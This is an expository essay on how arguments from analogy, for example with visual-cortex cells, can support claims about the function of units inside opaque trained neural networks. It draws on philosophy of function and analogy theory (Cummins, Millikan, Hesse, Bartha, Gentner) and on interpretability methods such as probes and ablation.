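# What analogy with better-understood systems can show about the function of an opaque AI system

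## Functions, opaque networks and the form of an argument from analogy

An argument from analogy starts from a likeness between two things and concludes that they are alike in some further respect. Archaeologists argue this way when they interpret an ancient tool by looking at how living people use a similar one. Researchers who study artificial neural networks also argue by analogy. A neural network is a mathematical system that learns a task from examples. Nobody designs its inner parts one by one, so people have to find out afterwards what those parts do. When a part behaves like a certain kind of brain cell, or like a part of another network that someone has already analysed, the obvious guess is that the two do the same job. How well the likeness supports that guess depends on which features they share and on what "the same job" means.

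### Training, weights and opacity

An image-recognition network takes in a photograph as a grid of numbers and outputs a probability for each label it can assign, such as cat, bicycle or teapot. It computes these probabilities through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes on the sum, usually after replacing a negative sum with zero. In the convolutional networks common in image recognition, a unit applies one small grid of weights at every position in the picture, so it responds to the same local pattern wherever it appears.

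The programmers decide how many layers there will be, how the units connect and how to score errors. They do not decide the weights, which begin as more or less random numbers. In training, a program feeds the network a labelled picture, and a formula called the loss measures how far the output falls from the right label. An algorithm called gradient descent then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

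w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here w is a weight, L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight grows, and η is a small number that sets the step size. After many steps, the network labels new pictures well. It has also acquired a good deal of internal structure that no programmer specified. Kästner and Crook (2024) stress in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that this learned structure is what a researcher has to explain.

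Language models such as ChatGPT learn from text in much the same way. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, use the first sentence of *Anna Karenina* as an example. Given everything up to "unhappy in its own", the model learns to raise the probability of "way". The model turns each word into a long list of numbers and updates the list layer by layer. In a step called self-attention, it adds information from earlier words to each word's list, so the list for "sat" can come to record that "cat" was the subject. Each layer usually runs several of these operations in parallel, each called an attention head.

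Researchers can inspect every part of a trained network and still not understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a researcher knows every weight exactly, can repeat any computation with the same result and can alter any number in the middle of it, which is far more than a biologist can do with a cell. They explain the gap between this access and understanding with a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr, who separated the goal of a computation from the procedure that achieves it, and the procedure from the physical steps that carry it out. With a trained network, researchers have the steps, as matrix multiplications, but lack the procedure. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) similarly argues that one could in principle write out a whole language model as a single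 enormous formula, but that the formula alone would not explain why the model behaves as it does in a particular context.

A trained network is opaque in the sense that we can inspect its inputs, outputs and parts without understanding how it works. Kästner and Crook describe a practical consequence of this in CLIP, a network that learned to match images with text. People could fool CLIP by sticking a written label on an object, so that it identified an apple labelled "phone" as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing had not predicted this behaviour, but it made sense once researchers found units inside CLIP that respond to both images and written words.

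### Features, probes and interventions

A feature here is a unit, or a pattern of activity across many units (a "direction"), that responds to an identifiable property of the input. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) gives the standard picture for image networks, in which some layers represent edges, lines and curves, and higher layers represent more complex and abstract shapes. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out a computation. Rabiza's main example is a curve-detecting circuit that OpenAI researchers studied in the image network InceptionV1. The circuit formed during training, without anyone building a curve module into the network.

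To find out whether a network's activity contains some piece of information, researchers often train a probe, a small separate program that predicts a property of the input from that activity. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a well-known case from 2022, in which Li and colleagues trained a language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the board or the rules. Probes trained on the model's internal activity then predicted whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, with an error rate of only 1.7%.

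That figure is impressive, but it could mislead in two ways. The activity might hold only a record of the moves, and the probe might have learned enough Othello to work out the board from them. Or the activity might represent the board without the model using it. Settling this requires an intervention, which means removing, replacing or altering some internal activity and seeing what changes in the output. Li and colleagues edited the activity identified by the probes to match a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit that board, even when this made them illegal in the actual game. The simplest intervention is ablation, which switches a part off.

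Interventions are better evidence of what a part does than probes are, but it is easy to read too much into a negative result. The philosopher Robert Cummins observes in *Functional Analysis* (1975) that his left kidney has the function of removing waste from his blood, even though his other kidney would keep his blood clean without it. A unit in a network may also have a duplicate, so if a researcher switches off the unit and nothing happens, the unit may still have been doing something.

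### What "its function" can mean

In the simplest, mathematical sense, a part's function is its input-output mapping, which is how strongly it responds to each possible input. One can measure this by feeding the network pictures and recording the part's response. Most claims about units start from this mapping, but it does not show what the rest of the network does with the response.

Cummins gave the classic account of function as causal role, meaning what a part contributes to something the larger system does. On his definition, x has the function of doing F in a system s, relative to an explanation of how s does G, when x can do F in s and the explanation succeeds partly because it cites that ability. His simplest case is an assembly line, where a worker's function is whatever the worker can do that helps explain how the line makes its product. Likewise, the heart functions as a pump when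 we want to explain how the body moves food and oxygen around. The heart also makes a noise, which seems an unlikely function only because people rarely want to explain anything that depends on it.

Causal roles are therefore relative to a chosen capacity. Millikan (2021), in *Biofunctions*, makes the point with a washing machine, which one could analyse for its capacity to clean clothes, to rattle the dishes in the cupboard or to warm the room. Nothing about the machine determines which analysis is right. She adds that causal roles do not allow for malfunction. For example, clouds have a role in the cycle that refills lakes and rivers, but a cloud that produces no rain has not malfunctioned.

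The selected-effect account of function allows for malfunction, because it identifies a part's function with the effect that explains why the part is there, and a part can fail to produce that effect. Larry Wright defended a view of this kind in 1973, and Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed it. *Functions as Selected Effects* (Neander 2022) defines the proper function of a trait as the effect for which natural selection selected it. The philosopher Justin Garson gives the example of zebra stripes. Biting flies avoid landing on stripes, so striped zebras left more offspring, and deterring flies is therefore the function of stripes even on a day when the flies land anyway. Similarly, Millikan says that a deaf ear still has the function of enabling hearing. Cummins had objected that what hearts do is causally irrelevant to why hearts exist, since genes build them. Millikan replies, rightly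 it seems, that nothing has only one cause, and that the pumping of ancestral hearts is one of the causes of hearts existing today.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can stand in for natural selection, and that the function of a configuration of weights lies in its contribution to reducing the loss. The case is in one way clearer than the biological one, because the effect of each weight on the loss is a term in the update rule. But traditional selected-effect theories require things that reproduce, and weights do not. Garson's looser theory requires only that some members of a population last longer than others because of what they do, as some neurons in a brain do. Even this may not fit gradient descent, which adjusts a single network and does not obviously keep some variants and discard others. Garson's theory also has to explain why hard rocks that outlast soft ones on a beach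 do not thereby acquire functions. For a network, it is safest to use "selected effect" in a modest sense, to mean the effect on the loss that explains why training produced or kept a part, and to remember that calling this selection is already an analogy.

The two remaining senses of "function" apply more naturally to whole systems. The first is the makers' purpose. Cummins imagines someone who explains the upright piece of a sundial by saying that it casts a shadow to tell the time. The explanation works only if someone put the piece there for that reason. It fails if the "sundial" is really a stone that fell onto a mosaic when an old building went to ruin, even if local people have told the time by it for centuries. The programmers of an image network intend it to label images, but they usually have no intentions about any one unit. The second sense is the goal that a system itself pursues,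 if it pursues any. Goldstein and Levinstein regard it as an open question whether language models have dispositions to act that are stable enough to count as pursuing goals, and the idea hardly applies to a network that only labels pictures.

An invented case shows how these senses of function can differ. A firm trains a network to tell ripe fruit from unripe, and by accident most of its photographs of ripe fruit show the fruit in crates with upright slats. One unit inside the network responds to vertical edges, which is its input-output mapping. Its output feeds a later unit that responds to slats and raises the score for "ripe", and this is its causal role in the network's performance on the firm's photographs. Gradient descent strengthened those connections because slats predicted the right label, so helping to detect slats is the unit's selected effect. The makers wanted the network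 to detect ripeness and did not know the unit existed. The firm then installs the network in an orchard with a picket fence, where the unit helps to label green apples as ripe. In Cummins's sense nothing has malfunctioned, and the unit has a causal role in a new and unwelcome capacity. In the selected-effect sense the unit is doing what training shaped it to do, but under changed background conditions. For the makers the product is broken. It would have been correct to call the unit an "edge detector", but that description alone would not have predicted any of these results.

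### The form of the argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the basic pattern of an argument from analogy, in which the better-understood system is the source, S, and the less-understood one is the target, T.

1. S resembles T in certain known respects.
2. S has some further property Q.
3. Therefore T has Q, or something similar to Q.

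The conclusion can be false even when both premises are true, so the premises can only support it. Arguments of this form sometimes lead to successful predictions. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds structurally similar to morphine, hoping they would relieve spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which until then only morphine had done. He guessed that it might share morphine's narcotic effects, and tests on animals and eventually on people showed that it was an effective painkiller.

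John Maynard Keynes, who wrote on probability as well as economics, named the parts of such an argument. The known similarities are the positive analogy, and the known differences are the negative analogy. The neutral analogy is what is known about the source but has not yet been checked in the target. Q always comes from the neutral analogy, because if it had already been checked in the target, there would be nothing to infer.

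The philosopher Mary Hesse laid out arguments from analogy in a table with one column for each system. She used "horizontal relations" for the similarities and differences between an item in the source and its counterpart in the target, and "vertical relations" for the connections between properties of the same system. In Schaumann's reasoning, the horizontal relations include the similarity between the two molecules and the similarity between the two curled tails. The vertical relation that matters is whatever connects the chemistry of morphine, or the curled tail, with pain relief.

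### The edge unit

An example from image recognition will serve throughout. A researcher finds a unit in an early layer of a trained network that responds strongly to edges of one orientation, say vertical ones, and weakly to others. Many cells in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cerebral cortex to receive signals from the eyes, respond to edges in this selective way. On the usual account in neuroscience, those cells contribute to an animal's perception of the shapes of objects. Perhaps the unit makes a similar contribution to the network's recognition of objects. Hesse's table for the argument looks like this:

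| | Cell in the primary visual cortex (source) | Unit in an image network (target) |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive analogy** | Responds most strongly to edges of one orientation | Responds most strongly to edges of one orientation |
| | Responds to a small patch of the visual field | Computes each response from a small patch of the picture |
| | Belongs to an early stage; some later stages respond to more complex shapes | Belongs to an early layer; some later layers respond to more complex shapes |
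| **Negative analogy** | Living cell that signals in electrical pulses | Arithmetical operation that outputs a number |
| | Product of evolution, growth and visual experience | Product of gradient descent on labelled pictures |
| | Part of an animal that uses sight to move about, feed and avoid danger | Part of a system that only labels pictures |
| **Neutral analogy** | Later cells combine its signals with others to pick out contours | Not yet known |
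| **Inferred similarity (Q)** | Contributes to the perception of shape | ⇒ May contribute to the recognition of objects by their shape |

The horizontal relations in the top rows are close, and anyone can confirm them by measuring responses. The argument also depends on a vertical relation, the connection in the cortex between responding to edges and contributing to the perception of shape. It assumes that the same kind of connection holds inside the network, which the top rows do not establish. They also do not establish that neuroscientists are right about the cortex, a premise that needs its own evidence.

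One could draw conclusions of very different strength from this table. The weakest is that the unit's activity carries information about vertical edges, which hardly needs an analogy, since it restates what the researcher measured. A stronger claim, about causal role, is that the network uses this information when it labels pictures. Ablation would count for or against it. The claim in the bottom row, that the information helps the network to recognise objects by their shape, is stronger still because it names a particular causal role. Both weaker claims were true of the unit in the fruit network, but this one was false, because the edges helped that network to detect crates. To test the claim, a researcher would have to trace where the unit's output goes and alter it along the way. A further claim, that training produced the unit because it helped with shape, concerns the selected effect.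 Ablating the finished network cannot settle this claim alone, since the reason a part arose may differ from the network's present use of it. Someone might go further still and conclude that the network as a whole sees objects much as an animal does. People slide from one of these claims to another quite easily, because the phrase "edge detector" fits all of them.

It also matters what the argument is supposed to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses in which an analogy's conclusion can be called plausible. In the first, the analogy makes the conclusion more probable, as John Stuart Mill thought every resemblance not known to be irrelevant does to some degree. In the second, the conclusion only deserves to be taken seriously, ahead of countless others that the evidence equally allows. In 1769 Joseph Priestley noted that a charged hollow sphere exerts no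 electrical influence inside itself, just as a hollow shell of uniform density exerts no gravitational pull inside itself. He suggested that electrical force might therefore weaken with the square of distance, as gravity does. The comparison picked out one law to investigate from a very large number of possible ones, but it would be odd to ask how probable it made that law.

The two kinds of plausibility are hard to translate into each other. Whether a hypothesis is worth testing depends partly on how much work the test takes and how much the answer matters, neither of which affects whether the hypothesis is true. Testing the edge unit takes fairly little work. A researcher with thousands of units to examine and a free afternoon could reasonably use the analogy with the visual cortex to choose which ones to ablate first, while thinking the guess about shape is quite likely wrong. But an engineer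 who plans to skip the ablation and trust the network in an orchard because its early layers look like an animal's needs the analogy to make the conclusion probable.

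## Resemblance as evidence, overall and in specific respects

The engineer who wants to rely on the edge unit without testing it needs a reason to think that one likeness brings another with it. Philosophers have given two main accounts of that reason. On the first, the more alike two things are overall, the more likely they are to share any further property. On the second, only a match in the few properties connected with the conclusion gives any support. The two accounts agree in easy cases, such as inferring that this robin has a heart because the last one did. They give different results for a brain cell and a unit in a network, which differ in nearly everything except the responses that caught the researcher's attention.

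### The case for overall resemblance

Aristotle described an argument from likeness in the *Topics*, as part of his advice on debating a sceptical opponent. His example is roughly that if a single body of knowledge covers both of two opposites, such as hot and cold, then a single sense probably perceives both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this argument is useful to a debater because the opponent never has to accept a general law covering both knowledge and perception. This also makes it attractive for neural networks, since nobody has a general law from which to derive what a given unit does. Aristotle held that any shared attribute makes two things alike to some degree, but he did not say how alike they must be before we may infer a further likeness.

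In Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), the sceptic Philo says that evidence is strongest when a new case is exactly like the old ones, and that every departure from likeness weakens it in proportion. Once we have found that blood circulates in some people, we do not doubt that it circulates in others. If we had seen it just in frogs and fish, we would have only a strong presumption that it circulates in people too. The inference from blood circulating in animals to sap circulating in plants is much weaker, and Philo adds that those who drew it hastily turned out to be wrong.

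Philo then uses the rule against the argument that the universe must have had a designer because it resembles a machine. He argues that anyone who sees a house can be certain it had a builder, but the universe is so unlike a house that the same inference yields only a guess. *Hume's criticism of the design argument* (Speaks, 2006) distinguishes this analogical argument from the argument that a designer best explains the order we see. The philosopher Elliott Sober has replied to Hume that an argument about how well design explains the evidence does not require the universe to resemble a house.

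In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill offered a reason to expect things that are alike in some respects to be alike in others. He thought that many of the properties we observe depend on deeper ones, about which we may know nothing. Suppose two plants have the same leaves and flowers. They probably share something in their makeup that produces both, and it may also produce a poison in the berries. So if one plant is poisonous, a botanist has some reason to suspect the other, even without knowing what makes the first one poisonous. Each further resemblance raises the probability a little, unless we know it is irrelevant to the conclusion, and each difference lowers it a little.

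Mill held that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, the probability is 0.9 that they agree in any further one. He limited this to kinds of things we already know well, such as plants, where the rest of botany supports comparing a newly discovered plant with a known one.

Roy Harrod gave the idea a more explicit mathematical form in 1956. Think of the source's properties as balls in an urn, white if the target shares them and black if it does not. The properties we have checked are a handful drawn at random. If θ is the fraction of white balls in the urn, the probability of getting k white balls in n draws is

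P(k) = C(n, k) · θ^k · (1 − θ)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k draws are white. If the target shared only half of the source's properties, ten draws would all come up white about once in a thousand tries. So when we have checked ten properties and all ten match, it seems reasonable to suppose that most of the unchecked ones match as well.

The best practical case for relying on overall resemblance is probably drug testing on animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that medical researchers run these tests without knowing every attribute that might affect how a drug works, and that they do so partly to catch reactions that no theory predicted. Because they do not know which properties matter, they cannot restrict the comparison to those. It makes sense for them to prefer an animal that is like us in as many ways as possible, and to hope that the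 relevant properties are among the shared ones.

### Why counting fails

All this suggests a rule in which the support for Q is a positive quantity p = f(n, r, s). It rises with n, the number of known similarities, and falls with both r, the number of known properties that the source has and the target lacks, and s, the number that the target has and the source lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dismisses a rule of this form as a non-starter, and the edge unit illustrates why.

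The probability Mill's method gives depends on how the properties are divided. The table for the edge unit lists three similarities and three differences, so the probability that the unit shares any further property of the cell is one half. But "responds most strongly to edges of one orientation" could be split into four entries, for a strong response to vertical edges, a weaker one to slanted edges, a still weaker one to horizontal edges, and hardly any to a blank patch. That makes six similarities out of nine entries and raises the probability to two thirds. A sceptic could instead split the difference "living cell that signals in electrical pulses" into being alive, containing DNA, using oxygen, having a membrane, releasing chemical transmitters, firing pulses and eventually dying. That makes three similarities out of twelve entries and lowers the probability to one quarter. Neither change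 reflects any new evidence about the cortex or the network. A defender of counting would have to say which division is right, and the comparison with balls in an urn doesn't help, because it assumes that properties are already separated as balls are.

The urn is also a poor model of how people learn about the properties, because whoever puts forward an analogy chooses what to compare. Naturally, an advocate picks out similarities and a critic picks out differences. The edge unit introduces a bias that doesn't depend on partisanship. If the researcher searched thousands of units for any that respond like cells in the visual cortex, then this unit is in the table because its response matched, and the match can't also be counted as a random draw.

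Even with an agreed list of properties and a fair sample of them, Mill's proportion would assign the same probability to any further property. Cells in the visual cortex, for example, contribute to the perception of shape, and they also respond less strongly after prolonged exposure to the same edge. Counting resemblances between these cells and a unit in an ordinary image network would equally support inferring either property in the unit. But an ordinary image network processes each picture independently of earlier ones, which rules out the second inference, while the first is worth investigating to anyone who knows how these networks run.

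Some similarities should not count as evidence at all. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out in 1964 that "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical form as "is congruent with", meaning equal in length, among line segments. Every swan has the same colour as itself. If one swan matches another in colour, the other matches it, and if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. The same is true of equality of length. Swans of the same colour are commonly found in groups, so by the counting rule we should have at least a little more reason to expect line segments of equal length to turn up in groups, which is absurd.

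Mill can escape this example because he excluded resemblances that we know to be irrelevant, and here we do know. But then his answer depends mostly on the exclusion, and his rule contains no instructions for applying it. Oddly, the less we know about what makes a unit useful to its network, the more similarities count in favour of the conclusion, because we can dismiss fewer of them as irrelevant. Mill presumably required extensive knowledge of both things to prevent this, but we hardly have that knowledge of an opaque network.

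### Life on other planets

In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued that it was "not unreasonable to think" that the other planets support living creatures of various kinds. Like the earth, they go round the sun and take their light from it. Several of them turn on an axis, so they must have day and night, some have moons, and all are subject to gravity.

The usual textbook criteria support opposite assessments of Reid's argument that other planets may be inhabited because they resemble Earth. Susan Stebbing, writing in 1933, thought the argument suggestive because its conclusion is weak and so needs only weak support. Mill rejected it because we know so little about the planets compared with what we do not know. Either way, a longer list of the same kind of resemblances would not have helped Reid much, since Saturn, which has no solid surface, fits his list as well as Mars does.

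Mill's discussion of the moon is better than his rule. The moon is solid and nearly round like the earth, gets about the same amount of sunlight, turns on its axis and obeys the same law of gravity. But it seems to lack air and water, which life on earth depends on. Mill reasoned that anything living on the moon must live by entirely different means, which would have to come from the ways the moon differs from the earth. The resemblances therefore count against life there. Counting similarities and differences could not produce this result, because one important difference has changed what all the similarities are evidence for.

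Even Aristotle seems to have looked for more than likeness when he argued from it. He explained the saltiness of the sea by comparing it with that of sweat, and supported the comparison with the causal principle that natural growth and generation always leave an earthy residue, as burning does. The chemistry is wrong, but if the principle were true, the comparison would be a good one even though the sea is unlike a sweating animal in almost every other way.

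### Causes and essential differences

Mary Hesse turned this kind of reasoning into explicit requirements in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966). Her simplest example, which appears in Bartha's *Analogy in the natural sciences* (2015), again compares the earth with the moon, this time to ask whether there might be humans on the moon. Both are spherical, but only the earth has an atmosphere. Counting gives one similarity and one difference, which favors neither answer. On Hesse's approach, the missing atmosphere rules out humans on the moon because humans need air to live, and the shared shape doesn't offset that.

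Her *causal condition* concerns the vertical relations, those between properties of the same system. The known similarities must be causally connected to Q in the source, and we must have no compelling reason to deny that a connection of the same kind could hold in the target. Her *no-essential-difference condition* requires that none of the source's essential properties and causal relations be among the known differences. She had in mind cases like the theory of heat, which physicists developed by treating heat as a fluid. A central part of the theory of fluid flow is that the total amount of fluid stays the same. In her view, the analogy was no longer acceptable once physicists discovered that the total amount of heat does not stay the same, however well the rest of it fitted.

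Under these conditions, an argument can fail completely despite a long list of similarities, which is impossible under the counting rule. Hesse did not try to measure degrees of support, so her account is better suited to judging whether a conclusion deserves to be taken seriously than how probable it is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Hesse applied "essential" to the comparison as a whole, when what is essential depends on the conclusion one wants to draw. Being alive is essential to the visual cortex if Q is needing oxygen, but it may not be if Q is helping to recognise shapes.

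Hesse also required the two systems to share some observable property, as echoes and reflections of light do, but this requirement is hard to defend. Engineers have predicted the stresses in a structure under twisting forces by building a system of pipes and measuring the water that flows through it. A steel shaft has almost no overall resemblance to water in a pipe, yet this argument from analogy is about as strong as one can get. The equations for the stress and for the flow of an ideal fluid have the same mathematical form, so a measurement in the pipes gives the corresponding value in the structure, within the limits of the idealisation.

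Bartha reports that by 1988 Hesse had come to think that all language is metaphorical and that scientific terms change their meaning as people extend them to new cases, and that she no longer offered criteria for telling good analogies from bad ones. He replies that meanings within an established field stay stable enough for such criteria to be useful, and that different types of analogy call for different criteria. John Norton, however, is sceptical of any formal rules for analogy. Hesse's worry has some force for the loose phrase "edge detector", since someone who carries it over from the cortex to a network may have assumed, without noticing, the similarity of function that the analogy was meant to establish.

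### Franklin's list

The causal condition is too strict as it stands, and the best evidence is an argument Benjamin Franklin made in 1749. He listed twelve respects in which lightning agrees with the "electrical fluid" that experimenters produced in the laboratory. Both give light of the same colour, move fast, follow a crooked line, travel through metals, make a noise when they explode, and persist in water or ice. They also tear apart the bodies they pass through, kill animals, melt metals, set fire to flammable substances and leave a smell of sulphur. Sharp points attract the electrical fluid, but Franklin did not know whether they also attract lightning. Since the two agreed in every respect that anyone could yet compare, he thought it probable that they would agree in this one too, and he called for an experiment to test it.

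According to Invention & Technology, Jean-François Dalibard confirmed in Paris in May 1752 that lightning is electricity, and the lightning rod applied the science to public safety.

Franklin's argument was good even though it fails Hesse's condition, since he knew of no causal connection between any of his twelve properties and the attraction to points. Experimenters had produced electricity many times, so they could see which properties go together, and those on Franklin's list correlated strongly with the attraction to points. Overall resemblance alone does not explain the argument's strength, even though Franklin listed many similarities and no differences, because Reid also had a list of similarities. Reid lacked comparable evidence because he knew of only one inhabited planet, and from a single planet nobody can tell whether life goes with having a moon, turning on an axis, or something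 not on the list.

So there has to be some evidence for the connection in the source, though the connection need not be a known cause. Franklin could also have listed differences between lightning and a laboratory spark. A flash of lightning is enormously larger, and Philo in Hume's dialogue warns that a change in size alone can have unexpected consequences. Philo adds that new experiments are needed to prove that such a change does not matter, and Franklin asked for such an experiment.

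### Shared systems of relations

The psychologist Dedre Gentner picks out the resemblances that matter in a different way. In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) defines an analogy as a likeness in which the same system of relations holds within two sets of things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. On her theory, known as structure mapping, a person who draws an analogy pairs each item in the source with one item in the target, so that when two relations correspond, the things they relate correspond as well. People prefer to match relations that belong to a system connected by higher-order relations such as "causes" over relations that stand alone. If part of the system is present in the source but missing from the target, they copy it across as a candidate inference, which they then have to evaluate. The inference must be consistent with the rest of the mapping and with what they know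 about the target, and if they have a goal in mind, it should be relevant to that goal.

People often reason in this way about electric current, using the flow of water as the source. A pressure difference along a pipe drives the water, and a voltage difference along a wire drives the current. In both cases the difference equals the flow multiplied by a constant that measures resistance:

Δp = k · (flow of water)

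Δv = R · (electric current)

A narrower pipe has a larger k, so we can project the candidate inference that a thinner wire has a larger R, which is correct. But the size of the effect doesn't carry over. For smooth flow, halving a pipe's radius multiplies its resistance by sixteen, while halving a wire's radius multiplies its resistance by four. We can't detect this difference from the mapping, only from knowledge of what happens inside pipes and wires.

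Structure mapping improves on a plain list of properties. For the edge unit, it means looking at what feeds the unit, what the unit feeds and what results, rather than at its response alone. But it is still in a way a theory of overall resemblance, based on relations instead of properties, because an analogy scores higher when more connected structure matches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of how this can mislead. Scientists have found microbes in frozen lakes in Antarctica, and in 1993 Christopher McKay noted that, by analogy, simple organisms might exist on Mars. Mars is frozen today but was warmer three and a half billion years ago. The match with Antarctica is therefore more systematic for present-day Mars, which makes the case for life there stronger by the structural score. But cold makes life harder, so the climate was probably more favourable on ancient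 Mars, where the match is worse. A score for matching structure does not distinguish causes that promote an outcome from causes that prevent it.

For this sort of reason, some psychologists, including Keith Holyoak, argue that causal analogies need special treatment. Gentner reports the reply that people draw inferences from causal, perceptual and mathematical analogies in the same way. That may well be true of how people reason, but the Mars example raises a problem about how they should reason.

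Psychological research gives a reason to be careful about where analogies come from. In a study by Trench and Minervino that Gentner describes, people had to argue persuasively about a new situation that was analogous to the plot of a film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% retrieved the film and used it, compared with 30% when the surface resemblance was low. A researcher who sees stripes in a picture of what excites a unit and immediately thinks of the visual cortex may be responding to the same kind of surface cue. In everyday life this is less of a problem than it sounds, because things that look alike often work alike, and experts get better at finding similarities in structure alone. It is harder to know whether things that look alike also tend to work alike inside a trained network.

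### The articulation model

The difficulties with counting, Hesse's causal condition and structural scores have the same remedy, which is to start with the connection inside the source and only then ask what the target must share. Bartha's 2010 articulation model is based on this idea. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, a good argument from analogy must meet two conditions. The first is *prior association*, a clear connection in the source between the known similarities and Q. This can be a causal relation, a mathematical proof or a functional relationship, and Franklin's correlation is enough for a modest conclusion. The second is *potential for generalisation*, some reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target. A known difference in any feature on which the connection depends is a critical disanalogy and defeats the argument, while other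 differences do not matter.

Geometry provides an example in which one can write everything out. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, one might conjecture that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. The prior association here is a proof. If a rectangle has sides a and b, its perimeter fixes a + b, and its area is

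ab = ((a + b)/2)² − ((a − b)/2)²

The first term on the right is fixed, so the area is largest when a = b. The proof relies on the fact that two positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, and it doesn't use the fact that a rectangle has four corners.

Next, we look for a counterpart in three dimensions. A box with edges x, y and z has faces of area xy, yz and zx, and the surface area fixes the sum of these three. The volume is xyz, and its square is

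(xyz)² = (xy)(yz)(zx)

which is again a product of positive numbers with a fixed sum. The feature on which the proof depended carries over, so the conjecture is plausible. To prove it, one would still have to show that three numbers with a fixed sum also have the largest product when they are equal. They do, and the box is then a cube. Rectangles and boxes differ in ways that look quite deep, and nobody had to weigh those differences against anything.

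The model works in the same way for claims about what something is for. Archaeologists in the Peruvian Andes found odd marks on the necks of clay pots from the ancient Moche culture. Potters in Peru today use similar marks to indicate ownership, so that they can reclaim their pots when several of them share a kiln or a storage place. The prior association is that sharing a kiln creates a need to tell the pots apart, and the marks meet that need. The argument that the Moche marks also indicated ownership therefore depends mainly on whether Moche potters shared kilns or storage. Whether their pots resembled modern ones in colour or thickness matters very little. If every Moche potter had a private kiln and store, the argument would still be weak however closely the pots and marks resembled modern ones.

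There is also a stricter version of the idea. In the 1980s Todd Davies and Stuart Russell studied cases in which we know a complete list of properties P₁ to Pₘ that together determine Q:

Q = F(P₁, …, Pₘ)

In an example adapted from theirs, a used car's value to a particular buyer depends only on its year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history. Two cars that match in all these respects therefore have the same value to that buyer, whatever their other differences. Such a rule makes the argument from analogy deductively valid. Researchers seldom have one, as drug testing shows, but the formula still helps them see what a comparison has left out.

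### The edge unit again

On Hume's scale of overall resemblance, the edge unit is further from a cell in the visual cortex than sap is from blood, since sap and blood are at least both fluids in living things. Someone who goes by overall resemblance should therefore put little trust in any conclusion about the unit that rests on the cell. That is sound advice for the engineer in the orchard, but a lack of overall resemblance is a bad reason for it, because by the same reasoning, the engineer who used water pipes to predict stresses should not have tried.

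Overall resemblance is a reasonable guide in animal testing because common descent has kept many of the organs and chemical processes of mammals similar. Common descent is itself a broad kind of connection, and it makes unknown relevant properties likely to be shared too. A biological cell and an artificial unit have no common ancestor, so the success of animal testing doesn't support the same inference about them. If they share functions, there must be some other reason, such as similar demands on the systems they belong to, and that reason would need its own evidence.

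The articulation model starts with an account of how the cortex works. Suppose that the usual account of edge cells is right. Many such cells cover different positions and orientations. Later cells combine the signals of those whose edges line up, and so pick out contours, which the animal relies on to recognize objects. Nothing in this account mentions living tissue, electrical pulses or evolution, so these differences are not critical, even though they looked large in the table. The difference in electrical pulses could become critical if neuroscientists found that later cells pick out a contour by the exact timing of the pulses, because a unit that outputs only a number would then lack something that matters.

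Each part of the account has a possible counterpart in the network. A convolutional network covers different positions by design, and a researcher can check for other orientations by measuring the other units in the same layer. The weights that lead out of the edge unit are crucial. They may feed a later unit that responds when vertical edges line up one above another, which would be a step towards an outline, or one that adds up vertical edges wherever they fall and so responds to any region full of them, such as tall grass. A network built on units of the second kind could recognise a texture without using the outline. This would be a critical disanalogy, and measuring the edge unit's own responses could not reveal it.

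In the terms of Davies and Russell's formula, a unit's contribution to the network's output is a function of several things:

contribution = F(the unit's response, the weights leading out of it, the rest of the network, the pictures)

The unit's resemblance to a brain cell shows what the unit responds to, but not how the network uses that response. If a researcher finds that the network combines lined-up edges and relies on the result, then the unit contributes to the recognition of shape much as the cell does. The network's lack of a blood supply, an evolutionary history or a body to steer would not count against this conclusion.

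Two networks can also be almost identical overall but differ in whether a particular unit has a causal role. Suppose an image network has five million weights, 576 of which carry the edge unit's output to the next layer. A copy with those 576 weights set to zero would have the same layers and training history as the original, and more than 99.98% of the same weights. Its edge unit would still respond to every picture exactly as before, but would have no causal role, because nothing would receive its output.

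A similar result is possible without tampering. The firm that trained the fruit network on photographs of crates could train a second network, with the same design and algorithm, on photographs of the same fruit without the crates. Both networks might well contain a unit that responds to vertical edges. In the first network, that unit helps to detect slats, but in the second it might help to detect stalks or do nothing useful. Although the two networks resemble each other far more than either resembles a brain, it would be a mistake to infer the function of one unit from that of the other.

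A weakness of the articulation model is that its requirement of no *known* critical disanalogy is easy to meet by not looking for one. A researcher who has measured only the edge unit's responses won't know of a later unit that uses them as a signal of texture, because she hasn't examined any later units. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the worry that the model may be too vague or too permissive, and the justification it reports for the model shows only that a conclusion merits investigation. That is enough for the researcher with a free afternoon, but the engineer also needs to know whether anyone has looked for a critical difference.

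## The view that likelihoods and local facts do the work

Elliott Sober thinks the likeness between two things is often irrelevant, even in arguments that seem to depend on it. He instead compares how probable the evidence would be under each of the competing hypotheses. John Norton reaches a similar view in *The Material Theory of Induction*. He holds that every sound argument from analogy rests on a particular fact about the two systems, and that the likeness adds little to the support this fact gives the conclusion. If either is right, the engineer in the orchard should spend little time on how closely the edge unit resembles a brain cell and more on what else could have produced the unit's responses.

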